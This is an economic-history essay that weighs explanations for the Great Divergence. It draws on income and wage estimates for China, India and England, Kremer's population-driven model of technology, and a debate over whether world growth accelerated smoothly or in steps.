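On either estimate, China as a whole was well behind the Dutch by 1600. But the Netherlands had 1.9 million people in 1700 and China had 138 million, so the fairer comparison is with China's richest region. Broadberry and colleagues assume that this region always earned 75% more than the Chinese average. That gives the region about $1,800 per person in 1700, level with the Dutch, and about $1,140 in 1800, little more than half the British figure. They therefore date the divergence from around 1700.

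This date depends on two uncertain numbers. The first, the 75%, comes from a comparison of the Yangzi delta with the Netherlands in the early nineteenth century, and nobody knows whether it holds for earlier centuries. The second is the high Chinese income of 1700. Solar finds it surprising so soon after decades of famine and war, and suspects that the population estimate behind it is too low. Without that peak, he thinks the delta may have started falling behind in the fifteenth or sixteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues accept that they overstated government spending, and so cut their estimates of Ming-dynasty incomes by about 14%, but they defend their population figures and their date.

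Goldstone uses the new figures to argue for a return to dating the Great Divergence after 1800. Broadberry (2021), in *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence*, replies that Goldstone has confused two very different patterns of growth before industrialization. The wage evidence also makes so late a date hard to defend. Britain was clearly ahead of China's richest region by the second half of the eighteenth century, but the estimates are too rough to show whether the gap began to open in 1500 or 1700.

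The evidence for India is thinner. The historian Prasannan Parthasarathi claimed in 1998 that weavers and other workers in south India lived as well as their British counterparts in the eighteenth century. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta disagree in *India and the great divergence* (2015), estimating that Indian income per head was just over 60% of the British level in 1600 and less than 15% in 1871. Indian income per head fell steadily through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and then leveled off. Their estimates before 1800 are fifty years apart and rely largely on a Mughal survey of 1595 and the records of European trading companies. These figures could easily miss a prosperous region, but they could not plausibly be so low if India as a whole had been as rich as Britain.

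### Farming too good to improve

In 1973 the historian Mark Elvin proposed that China had fallen into a "high-level equilibrium trap". By the eighteenth century, he argued, Chinese farmers had taken traditional methods almost as far as they could go. They chose their seeds carefully, manured and irrigated their fields, and often grew two crops a year. Harvests were very large, but they had to feed a very large population. Labor was therefore cheap, while land, wood, metal and draft animals were expensive, so sensible farmers and merchants looked for ways to save materials instead of labor. Small improvements brought little gain, and large ones required things such as chemical fertilizer and steam pumps, which only an industrial economy could supply.

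In Elvin's theory, a large population was one reason for China's technological stagnation, because it removed the incentive to invent machines. Income estimates are consistent with part of this theory. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that China's population tripled between 1700 and 1840 while its output rose by only 74%, so income per head fell by 42%.

The economist Justin Yifu Lin objected that China had not grown steadily more crowded. On Kremer's figures, its population fell from 115 million in 1200 to 81 million in 1400. Land per person must have risen, and labor-saving machines should have become more attractive, but no burst of invention followed, just as none followed the Black Death in England. The trap therefore can't explain why progress had already slowed when people were scarcer, though it may explain why Chinese workshop owners did not want a spinning jenny in 1770.

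### More trials or better trials

Lin's answer, in a 1995 article on what he called the Needham puzzle, is that the role of population changed over time. For most of history, he argued, farmers and craftsmen discovered new techniques by accident while working. A larger workforce made more of these discoveries, so China led. Later, inventors began to use planned experiments guided by science. A person in a laboratory can run more and better trials in a year than thousands of farmers, so population size mattered much less.

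Suppose every worker tries something new once a year, and the quality of the results follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. When the best existing technique scores 150, one trial in 3.5 million beats it, so 225 million people find about 64 improvements a year. Once the best technique scores 160, only one trial in a billion beats it, and the same people find one improvement every four or five years. If science then raises the average trial in a country of 7 million to 110, one trial in 3.5 million succeeds there. That country finds two improvements a year, nine times as many as the larger population, with a thirty-second of the people.

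Lin's theory accounts for both China's long lead and its loss of that lead. But it depends on science having mattered to production by the time Britain moved ahead. That is plausible for steam engines and chlorine bleaching but not for the spinning jenny. Incomes had also diverged before science did much for production anywhere, so the theory fits the nineteenth century much better than the eighteenth.

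Lin blamed the imperial examinations for China's failure to develop experimental science. Men who wanted to become officials had to memorize Confucian texts totaling more than 400,000 characters, and many kept taking the examinations into middle age. Passing brought wealth and rank that skill in mathematics or experiment did not. In Orlando's interview *Why Europe and China Took Different Paths*, Mokyr says more broadly that state control over knowledge tends to favor what is useful to the authorities.

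But the examinations were already important under the Song dynasty (960–1279), when China was at its most inventive. Lin can reply that Song inventors were mostly craftsmen, who never sat the examinations, and that the examinations did harm only once progress required science. Many talented Europeans also spent their youth studying Latin and theology. The difference may be that an educated European who disliked the Church could work for a prince, a city or a university, whereas in China the most attractive career was available only in the imperial government.

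### Coal and colonial land

Pomeranz thinks that China and north-western Europe were both running out of land in the eighteenth century, and that Britain escaped through luck, including the location of its coal. China had plenty of coal, but most of it was in the north-west, hundreds of miles from the workshops of the Yangzi delta. The north-western mines were also dry, so their owners worried more about ventilation than flooding and had little use for steam pumps.

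Britain's other piece of luck was access to American land. Pomeranz estimates that by 1830, replacing Britain's American cotton with wool would have taken 23 million acres of extra pasture, more than the 15 million acres of woodland that could have replaced British coal in 1800. Imports of American sugar and timber saved land too. The Yangzi delta also bought food, timber and raw cotton from other parts of China. As the population of those regions grew, they ate more of their own rice and spun more of their own cotton, so they had less to sell. Enslaved people on American plantations could not make the same shift, because their owners decided what they grew.

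This argument explains well why the two regions diverged after 1800. It works less well if Britain was already much richer by then, because American cotton became a large import only in the last years of the eighteenth century, after British inventors had built the machines that used it. Pomeranz needed coal and colonies to explain almost the whole difference because he thought little else distinguished the two regions. If the divergence began earlier, as he now accepts, other causes must have contributed.

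### Clans and corporations

In *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), Avner Greif, Joel Mokyr and Guido Tabellini trace the difference back to the Middle Ages, when they argue the Chinese and Europeans learned to cooperate in different ways. States in both places were too weak to provide schools, help for widows or protection from bandits. In China, clans, which were groups of families descended from the same male ancestor, increasingly provided these services. In Europe, unrelated people formed what the book calls corporations, including guilds, monasteries, universities and self-governing towns.

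Mokyr and Tabellini (2023), in *Social Organizations and Political Institutions*, trace this partly to religion. Between the sixth and eleventh centuries the Catholic Church discouraged marriage between cousins, adoption and the remarriage of widows, which broke up large kin groups. Confucian teaching encouraged people to honor their ancestors, which held such groups together. The resulting organizations differed in three ways:

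- **Membership:** people were born into a clan and could hardly leave it, while a European could choose a town, a monastery or a university.
- **Enforcement:** clans relied on loyalty and the threat of exclusion. Corporations dealt with strangers, so they needed written rules and courts.
- **Authority:** clan elders ranked above younger members, while members of corporations often chose their leaders.

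In *Two Paths to Prosperity*, a review of the book, Gaddo (2026) explains why this could affect invention. Corporations could admit any number of outsiders, so they could grow in a way clans could not. Europe ended up with many bodies, such as universities, that could support a new idea even when a ruler disliked it. Corporations also let people learn from strangers, as in de la Croix and colleagues' model.

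Dating the divergence to the Middle Ages is the most doubtful part of the argument. According to Conversable Economist's *Interview with Joel Mokyr* (2026), Mokyr thinks Europe and China were not very different around 800 and began to diverge during the Middle Ages. But clans began to spread among ordinary Chinese people during the Song dynasty, China's most inventive period, and continued to spread afterward. The early modern income gap appeared at least five centuries after that spread began. Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini can say that clans were good at preserving order and became a handicap only when progress depended on impersonal cooperation, but this makes the medieval date hard to test.

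Italy is another problem for the book's argument, because it had some of Europe's earliest universities and most independent towns, yet its income per head was lower in 1800 than in 1400. Corporations may have been necessary for industrialization, but comparing two civilizations does little to explain why Britain industrialized before the rest of Europe.

### Cotton, wood and empire in India

Parthasarathi's *Why Europe Grew Rich and Asia Did Not* (2011) argues that British inventors responded to problems that Indians did not have. Indian cotton cloth was so good and so cheap that it threatened British textile makers. Parliament restricted imports in 1700 and banned the wearing of most printed cotton in 1721, and British manufacturers then tried to copy the Indian cloth with machines. Britain was also short of wood, which pushed its industries toward coal. India already dominated the cotton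 trade and had enough wood, so it had less reason to mechanize or switch to coal.

This argument makes India's success a reason for its failure to industrialize. It is plausible for cotton, where British spinners struggled to match the strength and fineness of Indian yarn. But French manufacturers faced Indian competition too, and France banned printed cottons earlier than Britain did. Competition alone therefore cannot explain why the British built the machines, though it can explain why manufacturers wanted them. Parthasarathi partly credits government support for industry.

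Low wages are a simpler explanation. If Bengali laborers earned about as little as those in Beijing, machines that replaced them would rarely have been profitable, and on Allen's estimates a spinning jenny would have lost money in India. Parthasarathi replied that cheap food let Indian weavers live well on low money wages, but Allen and colleagues allow for food prices and still find that real wages in Bengal were low. Even if Parthasarathi is right about living standards, an employer's decision to buy a machine depends on what workers cost.

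Political breakdown worsened India's economic decline. The Mughal Empire fell apart after Emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, and decades of war followed. The British East India Company took control of Bengal after 1757 and used its taxes to fund further conquests. But by the estimates in *India and the great divergence*, Indian income was already falling in the seventeenth century, when the empire was still near its height, so neither event can have started the decline.

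Colonial rule came too late to explain why nobody in India had invented a spinning machine by the 1760s, but it matters much more for what happened next. Nineteenth-century governments in Germany and the United States protected their new factories with tariffs, while India's British rulers left its spinners and weavers exposed to Lancashire's machine-made cotton. Indian industry shrank after 1800. Comparing British and Indian growth after that date therefore provides very little evidence of how inventive a large population would have been if it had governed itself.

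### Three claims about scale

People who say that larger populations speed up technology may mean any of three things:

- **Nations:** a country with more people will advance faster than a country with fewer.
- **Isolated regions:** among regions that have no contact with one another, those with more people will advance faster.
- **The world:** technology advances faster as the total number of people who can learn from one another grows over thousands of years.

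China and India seriously weaken the claim about nations. A small country overtook them both, and China's own technology seems to have improved very little while its population more than doubled. In Kremer's formula, with land's weight set at a third, a population 2.6 times as large should cut income per head by 27% if technology and land stay the same. China's population grew by that much between 1600 and 1840, and income per head fell by 24% on the higher estimates and 15% on the lower ones. The formula then implies that technology improved by only 4% or 16% in 240 years, and by even less if farmers also cleared new land. These figures are as uncertain as the income estimates, but they would have to be very wrong for progress to have been rapid.

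Extra people may still have helped China while other things held it back by more. Kremer suggests that poverty could be one of them. In 1700 China had 22 times Britain's population. If the average Briton was only 1.5 times as rich, as the higher estimate of Chinese income implies, each person's inventiveness would have to rise with roughly the seventh or eighth power of income to offset China's larger population. If the income gap was closer to the threefold difference in wages between London and Beijing, the cube would be enough. But in his model, a sudden increase in population stops speeding up technology once inventiveness rises with the cube of income.

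Kremer denies claiming that more populous nations should industrialize first, because in his theory ideas eventually cross borders. Britain's success therefore doesn't contradict his theory. The British used gunpowder, paper and the compass from China and numerals from India.

His defense is sound for growth rates, but it still implies a prediction about which region should be ahead at any one time. Suppose that every idea takes 500 years to travel between China and Europe. Each region then has every idea that is more than 500 years old, plus its own newer ones. If people in both regions are equally inventive, China should have a lasting lead because it has had more people in every century since 200 BC, even though its technology grows no faster in the long run. This prediction fits the year 1100 quite well but does not fit 1800 at all. To reconcile the theory with 1800, one must assume either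 that ideas traveled quickly or that Europeans had become more inventive, and the second assumption brings institutions, culture or wages back into the explanation.

### Growth within Europe, China and India

Kremer also tested his theory on the three large regions separately, using population estimates from 200 BC to 1975. The population of each region grew faster when it was larger. The table shows his results and compares the growth each fitted line gives for 1750 with the estimates for 1750–1800.

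| Region | Extra growth per additional billion people (points a year) | Variation explained | Growth the line gives for 1750 (% a year) | Growth in the estimates, 1750–1800 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.55 | 55% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| China | 1.21 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| India | 4.08 | 78% | 0.44 | 0.16 |

This doesn't support the claim about nations, because the regressions compare each region only with its own past and don't test whether China advanced faster than Europe. The regression lines show almost the same growth in both regions in 1750, although China had 60% more people.

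They also can't separate the effect of a region's own population from that of the world's. Suppose one region always has a fifth of the world's people. When the world gains a billion people, the region gains 200 million. If growth everywhere depends on world population, the region's coefficient will be five times the 0.524 that Kremer found for the world, even if nobody in the region invents anything. His regional coefficients are larger than the world's, as we would expect, but they vary too much to fit this explanation neatly.

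The Indian result depends heavily on twentieth-century data. India's population grew by 2.2% a year between 1950 and 1975, largely because of medicine developed elsewhere. Kremer points out that the link with population was already statistically significant in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before industrialization affected either. Modern growth therefore does not account for the whole pattern, but this conclusion relies on the early figures, which historians trust least.

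Population growth is also a poor measure of technological progress in this period. Between 1500 and 1750, population grew by an average of 0.29% a year in China, 0.22% in Europe and 0.20% in India. By this measure, China would have been the most inventive of the three just before the Industrial Revolution, but income estimates suggest that much of its later population growth came at the expense of living standards.

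### Can the world claim be tested?

A claim about the whole world is harder to refute than one about individual countries, because there is only one world to test it on. Defenders of the population theory can blame institutions if a populous country stagnates, and wars if world population stops growing for a century. If they use these replies too freely, no evidence could count against the theory.

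Isolated regions offer the cleanest test because they could not borrow ideas from elsewhere. The main examples are the regions cut off by rising seas. Kremer adds ancient Britain, which lost its land link to Europe around 5500 BC and fell behind. Farming reached it only around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, both with immigrants from the continent. Britain, where the steam engine was later developed, was backward when its few inhabitants had to rely on their own ideas. But Britain is far from the Middle East, where European farming began, so it might have fallen behind even with a land bridge.

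His other addition, ancient Japan, is a bad one. He describes its early people as very primitive, but archaeologists have found that they made pottery more than 10,000 years ago, earlier than almost anyone else. A small, fairly isolated population could evidently be inventive.

The theory also implies that an industrial revolution was most likely to begin in the largest group of people in contact with one another. That group was the Old World, and the Industrial Revolution did begin there. But the Old World had about 97% of the world's people in 1500, along with most of its states, universities, merchants and coal mines, so almost any theory would have predicted the same.

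A better test would measure contact between societies. If historians could estimate how many people each society could learn from in each century, that number should predict its inventions better than its own population does. Turchin and colleagues' work on weapons is a step in this direction, though it doesn't separate invented weapons from borrowed ones. Tests like these could still count against the world claim, but the claim has become much less specific. It can help explain why technology advanced faster in 1700 than in 5000 BC, but a change that began in one country within a few decades is the kind of event Kremer leaves to institutions.

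## What English dates and counties show

China and India differed from Britain in so many ways that comparing them with Britain can't isolate any one cause. English history allows narrower tests, because records of wages and population go back to the thirteenth century. If English productivity began to grow before a supposed cause existed, that cause can't have started the growth. Since all English counties had the same Parliament, differences between them may show which local conditions attracted industry.

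### Working out productivity from wages

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. The simplest version of their method uses one equation for the real wage, W, which is the amount of goods a day's pay could buy:

W = c × A / L^0.7

Here A is productivity, L is the number of workers and c is a constant that reflects the fixed amount of land. As in the Malthusian formula, more workers lower the wage and better techniques raise it. Anyone with figures for wages and population can solve for A. If the population doubles and productivity stays the same, the wage falls by 38%. If the wage instead falls by only 20%, productivity must have risen by 30%.

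Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the exponent of 0.7 from the Black Death, which cut the population for reasons that had little to do with wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level.

England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose sharply. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Better techniques would have let the same number of people earn more, so productivity can hardly have risen in those 330 years. Later in the seventeenth century, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages implied.

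The table shows estimated productivity growth per decade in three versions of the model.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labor only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Its likely ranges are −1 to 1% before 1600, 1 to 4% between 1600 and 1810, and 3 to 8% from 1810.

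### When land mattered less

England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. By the equation above, that increase alone should have cut wages by more than half, but wages rose. Either productivity grew enormously or production had come to depend less on land. Rents support the second explanation, because they rose only modestly. They would have soared if land had stayed as important while labor and capital grew so fast. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that the weight of land in production fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860.

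They attribute this fall mainly to the steam engine, following Wrigley's argument about coal and land. The timing fits this explanation poorly, since Crafts found that steam did not catch up with water power until 1830. Coal burned for heat probably mattered more at first. Coal supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, 50% in 1700 and 79% in 1800, according to figures they reproduce from Wrigley. Yet their model keeps the weight of land constant until 1760, when their data on capital begin. Some of the productivity growth they find in the seventeenth century may therefore be the effect of coal replacing wood.

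The low figure of 5% a decade doesn't mean that inventors achieved little during the Industrial Revolution. Finding a way to get heat and power without woods or pasture was an innovation, and the first two versions of the model count it as productivity. But it also meant that a larger population lowered wages by less. Before 1760, doubling the number of workers would have lowered wages by 38% once capital had adjusted. By 1860, the fall would have been 27%.

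### How firm is the date?

Gregory Clark had earlier estimated English productivity from wages, rents and the return on capital. If all three rise together, the economy must be producing more from the same inputs. His series implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, which is very hard to believe because England had railways and cotton mills by then. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They also found that an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series had created a false drop of about 22% in the 1540s. The two sets of estimates are not independent, though, because the newer one relies on Clark's wage data and, before 1540, on his population trend.

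Stephen Broadberry's team estimated income instead of productivity, and found that British income grew slowly from 1270. This conflicts less than it seems with productivity growth starting in 1600, because plague could raise income per head without better techniques. The team estimated that British income per head rose by only 3% between 1400 and 1600, then by 45% in the next century.

But daily wages fell between 1450 and 1600, while income per head held steady. People may have made up the difference by working more. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that days worked per year dropped after the Black Death, recovered by the early seventeenth century and then kept rising. With their figures, the starting date stays the same, but estimated productivity growth rises to 3% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and 6% afterwards.

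The method also assumes that employers paid workers what their labor added to output. The results wouldn't change if employers always paid the same fraction of that amount, but if they gradually lost the power to underpay, wages would rise and the model would wrongly count the rise as productivity growth. Stephenson's doubts about builders' pay also matter here, because the main wage series covers unskilled building workers, but farm laborers' wages give similar results.

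A more serious limitation is that the model allows only two changes in the growth rate, one fixed at 1810 and the other anywhere between 1550 and 1800. If growth sped up gradually, the model would still show a sudden start.

The date is also less certain than the headline result suggests. The simplest version gives a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. The more detailed versions give stronger support for 1600. Work by Patrick Wallis and colleagues, summarized in Equitable Growth's *Puncturing the Malthus Delusion*, provides some independent support. They used probate and apprenticeship records to estimate men's occupations and found that the share in farming fell rapidly from the early seventeenth century, but they place the turning point a few decades later, around the middle of the century.

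### What a start around 1600 rules out

If growth began around 1600, the Glorious Revolution of 1688 can't have started it. In the simplest version of the model, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680. Growth also didn't jump afterwards. It averaged 4.2% a decade from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810.

This is strong evidence against treating 1688 as the beginning of growth, but it is consistent with North and Weingast's weaker claim that the new constitution helped growth continue. Earlier booms in Italy and Holland had faded, and England's might have faded too if its kings had kept defaulting on their debts. Wage series can't show whether it would have.

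The Industrial Enlightenment has a similar problem with timing, since the Royal Society began meeting only in 1660. An earlier change in beliefs could still have contributed, as could printing and literacy. Bouscasse and colleagues also mention the sale of monastic land, the arrival of skilled religious refugees and the growth of overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. The date doesn't help much in choosing among these causes because so much changed in England in the century before 1600.

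### The same population, with and without growth

England probably had between 4.5 and 6 million people just before the Black Death, and it had 6 million in 1740. Productivity was stagnant in the earlier period and growing by about 2% a decade in the later one, so the number of people in England can't explain the change.

Kremer's defenders can reply that the English were using ideas from a much larger population. His fitted line gives a rough check on this. In his model, the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of population times the weight of land in production. That weight is 0.54 in Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred version.

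| Year | World population (millions) | Technology growth implied by Kremer's line (% a decade) | Estimated English productivity growth (% a decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 360 | 1.0 | 0 (for 1250–1600) |
| 1750 | 720 | 2.1 | 2 (for 1600–1800) |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 3.4 | 5 (for 1810–1860) |

All three predictions fall within the ranges for the English estimates, though the first is at the very edge. Kremer's theory fits these estimates better than it fit Crafts's figures, partly because land has a larger weight here. World population growth could therefore explain some of the English acceleration. But Italians had access to much the same ideas and did not grow richer, so something else must explain why the English made better use of them.

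It is also unclear how much of the early growth came from new ideas. In the lecture *The Industrial Revolution and the Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2023), Mokyr argues that most British growth before 1750 came from trade and specialization, and that innovation gradually became more important afterwards. Productivity in Bouscasse and colleagues' model includes gains from trade, colonies and better institutions. If Mokyr is right, seventeenth-century growth is weak evidence of how fast people were inventing.

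Their study also poses a problem for Kremer, who used population growth to measure technological progress. They estimate that after a plague, England's population took at least 115 years, and perhaps as many as 356, to recover half its losses. If population adjusted that slowly, its growth in any one century is a poor measure of technological progress in that century. The delay matters much less for comparisons over thousands of years.

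### Low wages and skilled mechanics

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) asked why industry grew in some of England's 41 counties and declined in others between the 1760s and the 1830s. In the 1760s wages were higher in the south, the old center of the woolen industry. By the 1830s several northern counties had gone from among the worst paid to among the best.

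Kelly and colleagues begin their explanation with cheaper transport. According to the 2020 draft of their paper, England had 1,400 miles of navigable river in 1760 and added 2,600 miles of canals by 1830. Road freight charges fell by around 40% between 1750 and 1820. In a northern county with poor soil, farming would pay less once canals and better roads brought in cheap grain, and laborers would look for work in workshops. A toolmaker could then hire more helpers, earn more and pay for better training for his sons. The county would end up with many skilled metalworkers, who could later build textile machines.

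To test this, they compared the share of men working in textiles in 1831 with local wages in the 1760s and the supply of mechanics and toolmakers. According to *The Last Crusade*, a review of the published paper, low wages, skills and access to markets together explain about 70% of the variation in textile employment between counties in 1831, and over 80% in 1851. In the 2020 draft, a 1% larger share of skilled men was associated with a textile share about 2% larger, and 1% higher wages with one about 6% smaller. At those rates, a county with twice the share of skilled men would have had four times the share of textile workers, while one with 10% higher wages would have had 44% less.

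Mechanical skill and low wages explained little about where people made shoes and clothes or processed food, trades whose techniques were hardly changing. This makes the result for textiles more convincing, because if manufacturing in general tended to cluster in counties with skilled mechanics and low wages, these trades should have clustered there too.

### Did the mechanics come before the mills?

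Cotton mills may have attracted mechanics, rather than the reverse, and the measure of skill makes this hard to rule out. Kelly and colleagues took it from the 1851 census by counting men aged sixty and over, assuming that most had begun their apprenticeships in the late 1790s. By then Arkwright's water-frame was nearly thirty years old. Some of the men started even later, since a man who was sixty in 1851 turned fourteen in about 1805.

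They therefore predicted where mechanics lived using a measure that did not depend on the mills: watchmakers' apprenticeship fees between 1750 and 1779, which should have been lower where skilled metalworkers were plentiful. Using only the differences in skill that these fees predict, they again found that skill led to more textile employment. In the published version, this effect was about 50% larger than in the simple comparison, whereas the draft had reported no difference between the two.

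*The Last Crusade* finds the increase odd, since removing any effect of mills on skills should have made the estimate smaller. The estimate may have risen because a few old men in a census are a crude measure of skill. Random errors in such a measure make the estimated effect of skill too small, and using apprenticeship fees can correct for that. The review's other objection is harder to answer. Fees may have been low because a county already had growing trade or industry, which would also have attracted textile mills. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, for example, argue that Atlantic trade created much of the demand for skilled work around ports such as Liverpool.

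In his 2023 lecture, Mokyr reports that millwrights were a crucial source of skill for the textile industry. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), by Mokyr, Assaf Sarid and Karine van der Beek, studies wrights, the craftsmen who built mills and other machinery, using apprenticeships from 1710 to 1750. These men trained before anyone had built a successful cotton mill. Cotton mills are therefore unlikely to have created the whole pattern, although a county's trade or natural advantages could still have attracted both millwrights and mills.

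### Literacy, banks and coal

Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little about which counties industrialized. The bank result is easiest to interpret, because banks were concentrated in the richer south, where manufacturing was declining. The literacy result, though not very precise, fits the earlier evidence that schooling mattered little at first. Mokyr's lecture describes a measure of literacy based on convicts sent to Australia, who may not have been typical of their counties.

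Coal's effect is harder to isolate. Early textile machines ran mostly on water, so we wouldn't expect mills to need a coalfield nearby. But Kelly and colleagues also argue that cheap heat from coal helped England develop its metalworking trades over several centuries. If coal produced the skills and the skills attracted the mills, coal will explain little in a regression that includes skills, even if it was essential. For iron and other heavy metal industries, they found that nearby coal was necessary but not sufficient.

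The results for energy and markets also depend on how the researchers set up the test. *Roots of the Industrial Revolution*, a 2015 draft by the same three economists, found that neither coal nor water power had much effect. In his 2023 lecture, Mokyr reports that water power and skilled mechanics together explain over 85% of the variation in industrial employment, and that access to markets adds little. Skill remains important across these changes, but with only 41 counties, researchers can't conclude much about the other factors.

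### Why counties can't explain Britain's lead

Allen's argument can be reconciled with these results, even though industry grew where labor was cheap, because he compares Britain with other countries. If high British wages made it worthwhile to invent a spinning machine, a mill owner would still have preferred to put it where workers cost least. Low wages in Lancashire are therefore compatible with high wages in Britain as a whole.

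Comparing counties likewise can't show the effect of anything they all shared. Every English county had the same patent law and was free of internal tariffs, so neither can explain a difference between Lancashire and Norfolk, however much they helped both. Coal may have been cheap by French standards even in counties far from a mine. The study is good evidence about where industry settled within England, but showing that mechanics put Britain ahead would require comparable counts of mechanics in France and elsewhere. The migration of British artisans to the Continent suggests that Britain had more or better ones, but it doesn't show how large the difference was.

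The county evidence also shows that industrial growth can increase population. Lancashire's population more than quadrupled between 1761 and 1831, largely because its growing industries needed workers. The 1831 figures alone could therefore make a result of its industrial success look like the cause.

Few men built and maintained the machines. The 1851 census for England and Wales recorded more than 700,000 men over sixty, of whom 2,680 were working or former mechanics and another 1,539 were toolmakers. Mokyr estimates from these figures that there had been about 8,000 such men in the early nineteenth century. Mechanics learned from masters, so the number of new mechanics depended on how many masters could teach as well as on how many boys were available.

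## Did world growth accelerate smoothly or in steps?

Kremer's main claim concerns the whole world over thousands of years, so English records can't settle it. If he is right, growth should have sped up gradually, in ancient and medieval times as well as after 1750. If new institutions or a new culture caused the Industrial Revolution, growth could have stayed slow for millennia and then jumped. Several researchers have therefore tried to infer the cause from the shape of the growth curve.

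They mostly use the equation

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the world's population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. The table starts each case at a growth rate of 0.1% a year.

| B | Growth rate after one doubling (% a year) | Years taken by the first, second and third doublings | y becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 693, 693, 693 | never |
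| 0.55 | 0.15 | 576, 394, 269 | 1,818 years |
| 1 | 0.20 | 500, 250, 125 | 1,000 years |

When B is 0, the growth rate does not depend on size, and growth is exponential. When B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simple model. Between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises more slowly than size does. Growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above 0, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

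### Guesses about the ancient world

The years before 1500 matter most, because everyone agrees that growth sped up afterwards, but the figures for those years are very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

For still earlier dates, researchers guess the population density and multiply it by the occupied area. Edward Deevey put the population in 300,000 BC at a million by assuming 0.012 people per square kilometer on 85 million square kilometers. In 1984 Kenneth Weiss estimated that half a million people were alive at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC, assuming 0.28 people per square kilometer on 34.5 million square kilometers. Roodman (2020) noticed in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in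 the growth rate* that Weiss's density and area multiply to nearly 10 million.

Estimates of world output are weaker still, because before 1500 they are mostly population figures multiplied by a guess at income. David Roodman, then an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes that people in 10,000 BC lived on $400 a year at 1990 prices. He uses Angus Maddison's income estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and assumes that income rose and fell with population between those years. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although the Black Death probably made survivors richer. The economist Brad De Long added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods. Goods had improved before 1800 too, so adjusting only those two centuries exaggerates the jump in growth during industrialization.

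An error in the population estimate for a single date can reverse the apparent trend. On Kremer's figures, world population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, so growth seems to have sped up. But if the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed. Published totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but the compilers did not work independently, so the true error could be larger.

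### One trend or a few transitions

Garfinkel fitted the equation to population estimates starting in 10,000 BC and added later dates one at a time. He could not distinguish B from 0 until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was clearly positive for most of the record, but mainly because of one estimate covering 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

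Adding the years after 1750 makes B clearly positive, but a single jump in growth would also make it positive. If the world had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by 2% a year, the regression would still show faster growth when the world was larger. Kremer's close fit over the whole record therefore does little to distinguish a long acceleration from one big change.

In a newer method, archaeologists estimate ancient populations by counting the bones, charcoal and other remains that date from each period. In many regions the counts rise sharply within a few thousand years, often when intensive farming is thought to have begun, and then level off or fall. This looks more like separate transitions than one steady acceleration. However, old remains decay, and people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so some of the surges may not reflect population growth.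 Garfinkel himself thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that these counts are useless.

He leans toward what he calls a phase transition, a fairly quick change from slow to fast growth, and points out that most prominent economic historians believe in one. He also notes that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history. This is good evidence that bad institutions can hold growth down and that growth can surge without them. But South Korea could copy techniques from richer countries, which nobody could do in 1760.

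Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on Garfinkel's post that the data can't show an acceleration between the years 1 and 1500. He still preferred the gradual account because it is simpler. A model with separate growth rates for hunting, farming and industry has more numbers to adjust, yet it fits the years since 1500 badly because growth rose over several centuries instead of switching from one rate to another.

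Garfinkel answered that a phase transition could take several centuries, and that the figures for 1500 to 1800 are still rough. The arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes, which had little to do with the number of inventors, also raised population in those years. Garfinkel listed many ways industrial societies differ from earlier ones, including energy sources, transport, finance, laws and attitudes to commerce. Christiano objected that a long list makes a sudden change less likely, unless everything on it changed together. Garfinkel thinks much of it did, because some changes set off others. In Allen's theory, for example, trade raised wages, and high wages made machines worth inventing.

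The two views have now become similar. In a series with only a few rough figures per century, a three-century transition would look almost the same as a gradual acceleration with a lucky burst.

### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman also replied to Garfinkel, who accepted Roodman's two main criticisms. One was that Garfinkel had often tested whether B was 1, when the more important question is whether it is above 0. The other was that nobody can say how well a curve fits without first saying what random errors would look like. Suppose someone fits a population curve that levels off in 1950. The real population kept rising, so every error after 1950 is in the same direction. Random errors would fall on both sides of the curve, so the pattern shows that the curve is wrong.

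Roodman's own model adds two terms to the equation:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + a random shock

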